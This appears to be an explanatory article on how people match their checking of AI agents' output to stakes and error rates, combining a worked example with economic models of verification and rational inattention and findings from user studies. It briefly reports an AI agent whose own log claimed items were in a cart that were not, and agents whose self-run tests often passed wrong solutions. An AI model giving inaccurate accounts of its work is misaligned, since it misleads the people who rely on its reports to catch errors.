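# How people match their checking of AI agents' work to the stakes and the chance of error

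## What does it mean to match checking to the stakes and the chance of error?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, for example by running code, searching the web or sending messages. People who hand work to an agent get back a result that they did not make and mostly did not watch being made, so they have to decide how carefully to check it before relying on it. Checking everything fully would use up much of the time the agent saved, but without any checks every mistake would get through. Economists have models of how much checking is worthwhile, while psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have measured how much people actually do. It matters how closely people's checking matches the models, and whether they check most carefully where mistakes are costly or likely.

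### Three jobs for one agent

Suppose that Ines, who runs operations at a small company, gives an agent three jobs. The agent has to draft an internal note about the office schedule, make a change to the live production database that holds customers' orders, and compile a table of figures for a client. Here is her situation, with invented numbers.

| Job | Loss if she accepts a wrong one | Wrong per 100, in fact | Wrong per 100, as she believes | Time for a thorough check |
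| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal note | $10 | 30 | 30 | 1 minute |
| Database change | $50,000 | 1 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| Client table | $5,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 hours |

The first column of numbers gives the *stakes*, the loss that follows if Ines accepts a wrong output. The second gives the *actual error rate*, the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong. Ines doesn't know this rate, so she relies on an *expected error rate*, the share she believes to be wrong. She bases it on her own experience, such as a run of correct tables last month or an afternoon two years ago when the database work went wrong.

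The *cost of checking* is the time, effort, delay or money that a check takes from her. It is high for the table because she has to trace each figure back to a document. Experimenters sometimes set this cost themselves. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the measures that researchers use, mentions a study in which each verification used up 30 seconds of participants' time. The way an answer is presented also changes the cost. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) argues that source citations make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

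Matching checking to the stakes means checking more when a mistake would do more harm, and matching it to the chance of error means checking more when a mistake is more likely. Ines could do one without the other. Of her three jobs, the database change has the highest stakes, followed by the table and then the note, but the actual error rate is highest for the note and lowest for the database change. If she spends forty minutes on the database change, ten on the table and none on the note, her effort rises with the stakes and falls as errors become more likely. A colleague who rereads every note because the agent keeps getting names wrong, but approves the database changes without checking them, shows the opposite pattern. How much checking each job deserves depends on the combination of the chance of an error, the loss it would cause and how much a check can find for the effort it takes.

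The stakes and the chance of error both change from job to job on Ines's list, so an observer has to hold one constant to see how the other affects her checking. To test the effect of stakes, the observer could give her the same database change twice, once on a test copy that nobody uses and once on the live system. The observer could test the effect of the chance of error with two equally important client tables, one that the agent copied from a single spreadsheet and one that it pieced together from eleven scanned reports.

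Ines's beliefs complicate the second question. The *expected loss* is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. It is $500 for both the database change and the table, but by her estimates it is $2,500 for the database change and $100 for the table. If she checks the database change carefully and only glances at the table, she is acting consistently on mistaken estimates. Someone else might know that one table in ten is wrong and still only glance at it. An observer would see the same behavior from both, but better information would help Ines and do little for the other person.

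### What researchers can record

*Verification effort*, or checking, is the time, attention or money a person spends finding out whether an output is right before relying on it. Each check has a *detection probability*, the chance that it finds an error if there is one. *Overreliance* means accepting an output that is wrong. By this definition, even a sensible person will sometimes overrely, because a reasonable check can miss an error. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) likewise defines verification as a human judgment of the agent's output that may be imperfect.

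Attention is the part of effort that matters most, and nobody can read it off a log. Researchers record stand-ins for it.

Time spent checking is the easiest measure to collect, but it misleads in both directions. In *HANSEL* (2026), participants who could inspect and interact with the evidence behind a web agent's answers verified those answers correctly in less time, and with less perceived effort, than participants with a baseline interface. Judged by time alone, they would have seemed less careful. People can also spend time in front of a display without paying attention to it. Schooler and Casner studied pilots whose job was to monitor a flight, and according to UC Santa Barbara the pilots admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half the time. They missed a quarter of the altitude crossings they were supposed to catch.

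Counting the sources a person opens seems closer to measuring actual checking, but it matters who wrote the source. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The agent's log listed all three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant checked by reading the log, which was the agent's own account of its work, and believed it.

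Tests have the same weakness when the agent writes or runs them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line and found that they attempted some verification of 99.5% of their finished candidate solutions. Error signals were usually correct, but the reliability of a clean result as evidence of correctness averaged only about 52%. If Ines counts "the agent tested it" as a check on her database change, she is relying on that kind of result. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* adds that tests stop being independent evidence once the same AI produces both the code and the tests.

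Many agents also issue *permission prompts*, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, and log each answer. Someone who reads two hundred harmless requests and correctly approves them all leaves the same record as someone who approves all two hundred without reading. A high approval rate in a coding agent's logs therefore shows little about how carefully the user checked, unless we know what the agent was asking to do. Kohn and colleagues raise a related problem with using agreement to measure trust, which is that busy operators may go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare.

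Counting the errors people catch is an imperfect way to measure how much they check. Someone has to know where the errors are, and in ordinary work nobody does, so experimenters plant them. The count also depends on skill and on luck in the task, as well as effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks per person, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, an error that raises no visible warning. The code passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Self-described beginners fixed 17% overall and advanced programmers 57%. These gaps don't show that people differed in how hard they tried.

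### Why effort, detection and accuracy need separate records

The same experiment shows where checks go wrong, because the researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 usable cases with a silent defect. They had told participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, and in 65 cases (92%) the participant did something beyond running those checks. In 40 cases they examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements; most of the others reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. Participants fixed the defect in 28 cases (39%), including two where they reached the fix by another route.

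In one task, the agent had to write code that reconciled a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal this error, and neither did testing a cancelled charge, although that test at least addressed a stated requirement. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. That one test would have been more useful than ten of the others, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how well this code was checked.

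Participants in this study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on cases where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on cases where they did not. Some of the difference may be time spent on repairs, since a person who finds a defect stays to fix it. More surprisingly, participants spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful cases (62%) than in the unsuccessful ones (43%). They may have been reading and thinking during these pauses, though the researchers could not observe either directly. A system that measured engagement by keystrokes would have counted the pauses as idle time.

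Final accuracy is an even less direct measure of effort. Suppose one person's agent is right 98 times in 100 and the person checks nothing, while another person's agent is right 80 times in 100 and the person works hard to find and fix three quarters of the errors. The first ends up with 98 correct results and the second with 95, so the person who checked nothing scores higher. Most studies still record outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that researchers tend to treat as one: whether people suspect an answer, whether they verify it (and whether the attempt succeeds), and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measure reliance, and far fewer measure suspicion or verification directly. A person may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong with it.

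Changing an interface can affect speed, accuracy and confidence differently. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results are a good reason to distrust any claim of "better oversight" based on speed or confidence.

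### What people say about their checking

Surveys are cheap, and they can cover kinds of work that can't be staged in a laboratory. *Alignment Debt* (2025), for instance, measures whether respondents report verifying AI outputs and, if so, how many sources they report consulting. Such self-reports have some value. When people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated themselves more thorough than usual on a task, they had generally spent longer on it and run the code more often, and they were more likely to have caught the defect. Comparing ratings between people was not useful, because some people give higher ratings than others.

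Participants' confidence was a worse guide to whether their work was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, likewise reports a gap of 32 percentage points between participants' confidence in their ability to verify and their actual competence.

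Statements about what one *would* do are weaker evidence still. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described behaviour that fits a sensible model. One said that the tasks in the experiment felt unimportant, and added: "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." That may be true, but saying it takes no effort, whereas tracing the figures in a client's table takes Ines two hours on a day when she has other things to do. Another interviewee knew that their checking was inadequate and called it "more of a discipline problem" than one of awareness. An intention to check is evidence of what a person considers good practice, but it is weaker evidence of what they do than an observed check, which shows that they made the effort at least once.

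*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with conversational AI, reports only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. That count alone is not enough to conclude that the novices checked too little, because that also depends on how often the charts were wrong and how much an error would have mattered.

### The older research on supervising machines

For decades before anyone delegated work to a language model, psychologists studied people who monitor automation. Automation here means a machine doing something a person used to do, such as holding an aircraft on course or flagging a suspicious bag at an airport. In a typical experiment, a participant has several tasks to manage at once. A machine handles one of them and occasionally fails, and the researchers count how many of its failures the participant notices. Many later experiments with AI advice and AI agents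 use this design and much of the same vocabulary.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, treats these two problems as overlapping. *Complacency* is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of one's own judgment. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. The review found both complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

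Competing tasks play much the same role when people use agents. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review the result, which is close to the condition under which complacency appears. The error rates are less comparable. An autopilot does one narrow job repeatedly, so an experimenter can fix a single failure rate and let the participant learn it. Ines's agent does three jobs before lunch, each with a different error rate, and she may see too few of each kind to learn any of the rates.

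Some of these researchers noticed early that counting missed failures is a flawed measure, because an operator who misses one may have been looking at something that needed attention more. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* therefore calculates how often the operator of a flight simulation should look at each task, and scores the operator's whole pattern of looking. By this measure, an operator can miss a failure and still have divided their attention well.

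## How much checking is worth its cost?

Before anyone can judge whether a person divided their attention well, they need to know how much attention each task deserved. The simplest calculation treats a check as something a person either does or skips. The cost of a check is certain, but it prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the check finds the error. It is therefore worth doing when

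p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance of an error, d the detection probability, L the stakes and C the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the check removes, so this is the *expected-loss rule*.

Suppose that Ines values her time at $1 a minute and that a thorough check finds 98% of errors. Checking the internal note costs $1 and prevents an average loss of $2.94 (0.30 × 0.98 × $10). Checking the database change costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $490. Checking the client table also prevents $490 on average, but costs $120. All three checks are worth doing. But Ines relies on her own estimates of the error rates, and she thinks only 2 client tables in 100 are wrong. She therefore expects the two-hour check to prevent an average loss of only $98, which is less than it costs, and skips it. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 2.4%, slightly above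 her estimate and far below the true rate of 10%.

The rule is crude because under it she either checks for two hours or doesn't check at all. Most checks can be stopped partway, and a short check is often better than either.

### Letting the effort vary

The best amount of time to spend checking depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time. A common assumption is that each extra minute finds the same fraction of the errors that are still hidden. The probability of detecting an error within s minutes is then 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how quickly the person finds errors. If α is 0.2, the person takes five minutes on average (1/α) to find an error that is there. They have an 18% chance of finding it in the first minute, 63% within five minutes and 86% within ten.

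If a minute of checking costs c, the net benefit of checking for s minutes is

pL(1 − e^(−αs)) − cs.

Checking for slightly longer prevents further expected loss at a rate of αpL e^(−αs) per minute. This rate falls as s grows, because fewer errors are left to find. The person should stop when it has fallen to c, which happens at

s* = (1/α) ln(αpL/c).

If αpL is no larger than c, even the first moment of checking costs more than it saves, and the best amount is zero. With α = 0.2, c = $1 and an error probability of 5%, the formula gives these results:

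| Stakes (L) | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Expected loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0 minutes | 0% | $5 |
| $1,000 | 11.5 minutes | 90% | $5 |
| $10,000 | 23 minutes | 99% | $5 |

The formula uses only the product of the stakes and the chance of error, so a 5% chance of losing $1,000, a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 0.5% chance of losing $10,000 all warrant 11.5 minutes of checking. Checking time grows with the logarithm of that product, so making the stakes ten times larger adds 11.5 minutes whether they start at $1,000 or at $10,000. Someone who spends only twice as long on a job that matters ten times as much may therefore be behaving sensibly. With a 5% chance of error, checking isn't worthwhile when the stakes are below $100.

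The last column shows a less obvious result. Whenever checking is worthwhile, the best amount leaves the same expected loss, c/α, which here is $5. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint about how to measure the time AI saves, derives the same formula with the cost of repairs included and draws out what it means for better AI. A better agent saves the person time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate is so low that checking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the stakes are $1,000 and the agent goes from being wrong 5% of the time to 2.5%. The best checking time falls from 11.5 minutes to 8, but 0.5% of outputs still go out with an error, as before. In Lijo's own example, a defect takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if missed. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective.

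None of this mathematics is new. Lijo traces the exponential curve to a 1946 report on search that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy. The logarithm also appears when a searcher has to spread effort over an area. In the solution in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022), effort in each place grows with the logarithm of how likely the target is to be there, and unlikely places get none. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains that this happens because the searcher works wherever the return is highest at that moment and stops once the return has fallen to a threshold. Researchers on industrial inspection have also asked when people looking for flaws should stop. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives a best stopping time from an economic model, and *A test of economic models of stopping policy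 in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995) tests models of this kind.

For Ines, a check that finds 98% of errors in 20 minutes has an α of 0.2. The client table takes six times as long to check, so its α is about 0.033. The note takes one minute to check, so its α is 4.

| Job | Best checking time at the actual error rate | Best checking time at the rate she believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal note | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
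| Database change | 23 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Client table | 84 minutes | 36 minutes |

The database change and the table have the same expected loss, $500, but the table deserves almost four times as much of her time because its errors are harder to find. Even with her mistaken belief about the table, she should not skip it. By her own estimates, 36 minutes would find 70% of the errors, whereas the full two hours would cost more than it saved. (If she had only an hour for all three jobs, the cost of a minute on one of them would be whatever that minute could have achieved on the others.)

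### Why good and bad checkers can both look careless

The value of α depends on the person as well as the job. Keep the stakes at $1,000 and the error probability at 5%, and compare four people who differ only in how fast they find errors:

| α | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Expected loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0 minutes | 0% | $50 |
| 0.05 | 18.3 minutes | 60% | $20 |
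| 0.2 | 11.5 minutes | 90% | $5 |
| 1 | 3.9 minutes | 98% | $1 |

The slowest checker needs 50 minutes on average to find an error, and the expected loss is only $50, so it isn't worth starting. The fastest checker is done in four minutes. Checking time peaks in between, at an α of about 0.054. Someone who judged care by checking time alone would rate the best and worst checkers as the least careful, although all four people are doing what suits them best.

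This also makes it hard to predict how a better checking tool will change the time people spend checking. A tool that raises someone from 0.02 to 0.05 will make them start checking, while one that raises them from 0.2 to 1 will cut their checking time by two thirds. Both improvements reduce the loss from missed errors.

The person with an α of 0.02 can't solve their problem by checking more diligently. They might do better to ask someone else to check, or not to give the job to the agent.

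### When the worker could do the job by hand

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the decision to delegate together with the decision to check. Their worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to an AI system, and s, the effort put into checking the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker gets the task right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. A worker who finds an error in the AI's output redoes the task from the start. The chance of ending up with a correct result is

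(1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w,

where φ(s) is the detection probability. The result can be right because the worker did the task correctly by hand, because the AI did, or because the AI failed and the worker caught the error and then got it right.

Let b be what the worker gains from a success and ℓ what the worker loses from a failure, so that turning a failure into a success is worth b + ℓ. Let C_w be the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues define the *verification surplus* as

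(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

This has the same form as the net benefit of checking in Ines's case, with 1 − p_a as the chance of an error and the term in square brackets in place of L. That term is smaller than the full value of a success because redoing the task takes effort and may fail.

The worker picks the effort that makes this surplus largest, then compares delegating with doing the task by hand. People who are efficient at the task tend to do it themselves. People who are slow at the task and poor at spotting errors delegate without checking, and those who are good at spotting errors delegate and check.

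A small difference in ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. For a given level of checking, each extra bit of delegation adds the same amount to the worker's payoff, so if delegating some of the work is worthwhile, delegating all of it is better. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and is right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI. Checking at full effort reduces the payoff by 1, as does doing the task by hand. The detection curve is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), which flattens out much as the exponential does. With an α of 0.35, the worker does everything by hand, but with an α of 0.36, the worker delegates everything and checks at about three quarters of full effort.

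The shift from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual in this version because checking effort rises from zero. The shift becomes a jump if a little checking finds almost nothing, as Huang and colleagues show with a different detection curve.

### When the employer has more to lose

The worker in this model maximises their own payoff, but someone else often bears most of the loss. In the illustrative setting, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Consider a worker who is slower at the task, so that doing it by hand costs 2, and who is bad at finding errors (α = 0.1). Their payoffs work out as follows:

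| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates and checks at full effort | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker and the employer rank the options in opposite orders. Unchecked delegation saves the worker 2 in effort and loses them 1.4 through extra failures. It saves the employer 0.6 and loses them 2.6 through extra failures. The worker knows exactly how often the AI fails, and not checking is still their best choice, so the choice doesn't come from laziness or overconfidence.

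A more accurate AI system can lower the employer's payoff. Suppose the worker who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 is also bad at finding errors. When the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and the employer's payoff is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates without checking and the employer's payoff drops to 6.2. A small improvement in checking ability can also lower the payoff. When the worker with an α of 0.35 improves to 0.36, they begin to delegate, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to about 7.05. Larger improvements in checking raise the employer's payoff.

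Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for checking when the employer can observe it. In their example, this payment leads workers to delegate and check more often, and it narrows the range of abilities for which AI harms the employer, though some harm remains. The approach requires a good measure of checking, since paying for keystrokes or approvals would reward the wrong thing.

Customers who buy answers from a firm that runs an agent can face the same problem. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which these firms choose how much to check and customers cannot see how much they do. As in the exponential model above, the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially as the firm checks more. A firm that places no value on future business does no checking. If one bad answer makes a customer leave for good, firms check to protect their future profit,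 and they check more when a larger share of their customers has a lot at stake. In this case, customers' losses affect how much a firm checks only through the business it could lose.

Both papers are theoretical. Iyidogan and Ozkes give a numerical example but no data. Huang and colleagues chose their main parameters to make the different ways of working visible, and they do not estimate how many workers fall into each group. They also fit the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses, but they describe this as a way to map data to parameters, not as a validation. In 38 cases, the clinician labelled all 14 conditions correctly 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with AI, while the AI alone did so 36.8% of the time. From these figures and the recorded times, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

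That fit cannot show whether the clinician checked the right amount, because Huang and colleagues assume that the observed effort was the best choice and use this to work out how much a correct diagnosis was worth to the clinician. They set the employer's stakes themselves. They also adjusted the clinician's times, which were longer with the AI than without it, because they attributed part of the difference to using the interface. The conflict between worker and employer follows from the mathematics, but how common it is in actual workplaces is unknown.

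### What the formulas take for granted

Ines needs to put an error rate into the formula, and her estimates for two of the jobs are off by a factor of five. She trusts the agent too much on the client table, which costs her $72 on average, counting both her time and the errors that get through, and too little on the database change, which costs her only $4. Much of that gap arises because errors in the table take longer to find, but trusting an agent too much also costs more in general than trusting it too little by the same factor. Lijo shows that if a person believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and still checks a little, the mistake costs (c/α)(m − 1 − ln m) on average. On any one job, trusting the agent five times too much therefore costs about three times as much as trusting it five times too little.

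Lijo also tested the effect of a false error rate, though only on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company filings. In one comparison, the true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, all because it had looked up fewer figures. The comparison used 40 drafts and one model whose instructions spelled out the costs, so it shows that the arithmetic works for a checker that follows it, but not whether people follow it.

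Learning the true error rate takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some threshold, a person needs an unbroken run of clean results whose length is about three divided by that threshold. Ines could reasonably stop checking client tables if fewer than 0.6% were wrong, and she would need about 500 clean tables to establish that. For the database change, the threshold is 0.01%, so she would need about 30,000 clean changes. With stakes that high, her own experience will never justify giving up the checks. The formula also undervalues her early checks, since each one helps her judge later outputs as well as protecting the current one.

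The shape of the detection curve is also an assumption. Lijo's AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An exponential curve fits these results somewhat better than a straight line, but it never reaches 100%, whereas the reviewer did because nine lookups covered every figure in the brief. The yes-or-no rule is better suited to checks that are useless until complete, such as confirming that a set of accounts balances. The logarithmic relationship no longer holds with other detection curves, but Lijo proves that, with any curve, a person who thinks errors are rarer never has reason to check more.

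Errors in an agent's work are often connected, but the formulas treat each output separately. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) studies chains in which each step can add a new error or inherit one from the step before. If nothing else changes, a stronger check is worth using when its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. But a check made early in the chain also protects every later step. Suppose each step adds an error 5% of the time. By the paper's formula, if the checks catch 20% of inherited errors, about 21% of outputs are wrong in the long run, and if they catch 50%, about 10% are. Someone who looked at only one step would expect the error rate to fall by 6 percentage points, but in the long run it falls by 11.

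A checker can also fail for the same reason as the agent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule them. In one setting, something misleads all the workers in one case in ten. Each worker is wrong 80% of the time in those cases and 20% of the time in the rest. Voting removes most of the ordinary mistakes, so about 85% of the wrong majority answers come from the misleading cases. A verifier that is right 98% of the time in ordinary cases, but is misled whenever the workers are, would miss all of those wrong answers. Ines would likewise miss errors the agent had copied from an outdated spreadsheet if she checked the client table against that same spreadsheet. For d, she needs her chance of finding the errors this agent makes, and her success at finding errors in general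 may be a poor guide to it.

Ines also has to estimate the loss. Her $5,000 for a bad client table has to cover a refund, an awkward phone call and perhaps a lost client, and she can't know these in advance. Because of the logarithm in the formula, an estimate of the loss that is off by a factor of two changes her best time on the database change by only three and a half minutes. She can also calculate how large the loss must be to justify a check, like Lijo's *break-even defect cost*, the price of an error at which a tool stops paying for itself. The two-hour check of the table is worthwhile if a bad table would cost more than about $1,220, and she can probably judge whether it would without knowing the exact figure.

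The average loss is a less suitable guide when the worst case is ruinous. If losing $50,000 would close the company, a 1% chance of it is worse for Ines than a certain loss of $500, and she should check for longer than the formula indicates. It also matters who bears the loss. An error in a medical record may harm the clinic little and the patient a great deal, and adding the two losses together requires a judgment about whose losses count.

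Finally, finding an error helps only if the person can do something about it. If a repair in the $1,000 example costs $200 and works three times in four, finding an error is worth $550 on average, and the best checking time drops from 11.5 minutes to 8.5. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants who recognised a defect usually went on to fix it, so repair was a smaller obstacle than detection. With an agent that acts on live systems, the timing of the check may matter more than the person's skill. If the agent has already deleted the customers' orders and there is no backup, Ines gains very little by finding the mistake, so she needs to do her 23 minutes of checking before she approves the change.

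## What changes when attention itself is costly?

In the formulas for minutes of checking, errors turn up at a fixed rate and Ines chooses only when to stop. In practice she also chooses what to look for. She can skim a draft for its tone, look up the one price it mentions, or check whether it answers the right question, depending on what she expects to be wrong. Economic models of *rational inattention* cover this wider choice. In them, a person decides what to learn, uses up attention learning it, and then acts on the result.

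### Putting a price on learning

The economist Christopher Sims introduced the approach in papers of 1998 and 2003, and Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices between a few separate options. They make the cost of learning proportional to how much uncertainty it removes, and they measure uncertainty by its *entropy*. For an output that is wrong with probability p, the entropy is

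−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A person's uncertainty about whether the output is right, measured as entropy in nats, is highest at 0.69, when the output is equally likely to be right or wrong. It is about 0.33 when the chance of error is 10%, about 0.06 when the chance is 1%, and zero when the person is certain.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which looking reduces this uncertainty. The person pays λ for each unit. If λ is $5, finding out for certain whether an output is right costs $3.47 when the chance of error is 50% and $1.63 when it is 10%. λ is higher for someone who is tired or reading work from an unfamiliar field.

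In Sims's 2003 paper, people have a fixed capacity for information. Someone already using all of it can't learn more when the stakes rise, so the version in which each unit of information takes effort is more useful here.

The theory assumes only that people don't waste attention, and leaves open how they learn. For example, they never check for a difference that wouldn't affect what they do. If Ines would rewrite a letter whether its date or its address was wrong, she has no reason to find out which one is wrong.

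Some uncertainty usually remains, so the same person may treat two identical outputs differently. Matějka and McKay show that, under the best strategy, the probability of choosing option i is

q_i e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j q_j e^(v_j/λ),

where v_i is what the option is really worth on this occasion and q_i is how often the person chooses it across all occasions. The q terms carry the person's prior beliefs. When attention is cheap, the true payoffs dominate the choice. When it is expensive, the person mostly does what seemed best before looking.

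### Accept, redo or read first

Suppose Ines's agent also drafts short replies to customers. Sending a wrong reply costs her $10 (L), writing one herself costs $1 of her time (r), and her own replies are always right. She can send a draft unread, write her own reply without reading the draft, or read the draft and then decide. If she couldn't read the drafts, she would send them whenever fewer than 10% (r/L) were wrong and write her own replies otherwise.

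With reading allowed, the choice rule determines how sure she has to be before she does either. Let a be the chance that a draft she sends after reading is wrong, and b the same chance for a draft she rewrites after reading. The rule implies that

a/b = e^(−(L−r)/λ) and (1 − a)/(1 − b) = e^(r/λ).

Solving the two equations gives

a = (e^(r/λ) − 1)/(e^(L/λ) − 1),

b = (e^(r/λ) − 1)/(e^(r/λ) − e^(−(L−r)/λ)).

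Reading the draft is worthwhile for Ines only if the chance of error beforehand is between a and b. If it is below a, being surer is not worth the attention, so she sends the draft unread. If it is above b, she rewrites the draft without reading it. With λ at $5, a is about 3.5% and b about 21%.

| Drafts that are wrong | What Ines does | Share of wrong drafts she sends | Share of good drafts she rewrites | Attention spent per draft |
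| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Sends all unread | 100% | 0% | $0 |
| 5% | Reads, then decides | 63% | 7% | $0.08 |
| 10% | Reads, then decides | 22% | 33% | $0.19 |
| 15% | Reads, then decides | 8% | 61% | $0.16 |
| 30% | Rewrites all unread | 0% | 100% | $0 |

Ines gives drafts the most attention when about 11% of them are wrong, which is close to the error rate at which, without checking, she would be torn between sending and rewriting. She gives them none when they are very reliable or very unreliable. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which a rationally inattentive person considers only some of the available options. When 2% of drafts are wrong, for example, Ines never considers rewriting.

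Her mistakes are biased towards what she already believed. She sends 63% of the wrong drafts if she expects 5% to be wrong, but only 8% if she expects 15%, although the stakes and the effort of attention are the same. This bias hurts her results when her expectation is mistaken. If she expects 5% and the true figure is 10%, she sends about six wrong replies in every hundred, compared with two if she had known.

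This also means that a better agent can lead Ines to send more wrong replies. When the share of wrong drafts falls from 10% to 5%, the number she sends rises from about 2.2 to 3.2 per hundred. Ines is still better off, because her total cost per draft (losses, rewriting and attention) falls from 79 cents to 48 cents, but her customers may not be. In the exponential model of checking time, by contrast, a better agent didn't change the rate at which errors got through, as long as checking was still worthwhile.

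Higher stakes mainly make reading worthwhile at lower error rates. If a wrong reply costs $20 instead of $10, the lower threshold falls from 3.5% to about 0.4%, so with 2% of drafts wrong, Ines goes from reading nothing to catching 81% of the errors. The upper threshold also falls, from 21% to about 18%, so with 20% of drafts wrong, she stops reading and rewrites everything. An observer who saw that she had stopped reading, but not that she was rewriting, might conclude that she had become careless.

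The range depends as much on the price of attention, λ, as on the stakes, L. With L back at $10, a λ of $10 narrows the range to between 6% and 15%, and a λ of $1 widens it to between 0.008% and 63%.

### Laboratory tests of the theory

The theory can be tested even though nobody can observe λ directly. Any single lapse could be explained by assuming that λ was high, but the theory also restricts how a person's choices fit together. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a test that needs only a record of what people chose in each situation. The test requires that people act sensibly on what they have learned, and that they could not do better by swapping the attention they gave to one problem with the attention they gave to another. In a simple task with two answers, the second requirement means that accuracy must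 not fall when the reward for being right rises.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, applied these tests in four experiments with students. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and participants had to judge, for instance, whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting. They also gained nothing by finishing early, since everyone had to stay until the last person was done. Any errors therefore came from unwillingness to make the effort.

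In the experiment on rewards, 52 people answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point gave a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. 81% of participants did not significantly violate either requirement, so most people behaved as if they were weighing a cost of attention against the reward. That cost varied widely between people. Some guessed at every reward level, some were nearly perfect at every level, and others worked harder when more was at stake.

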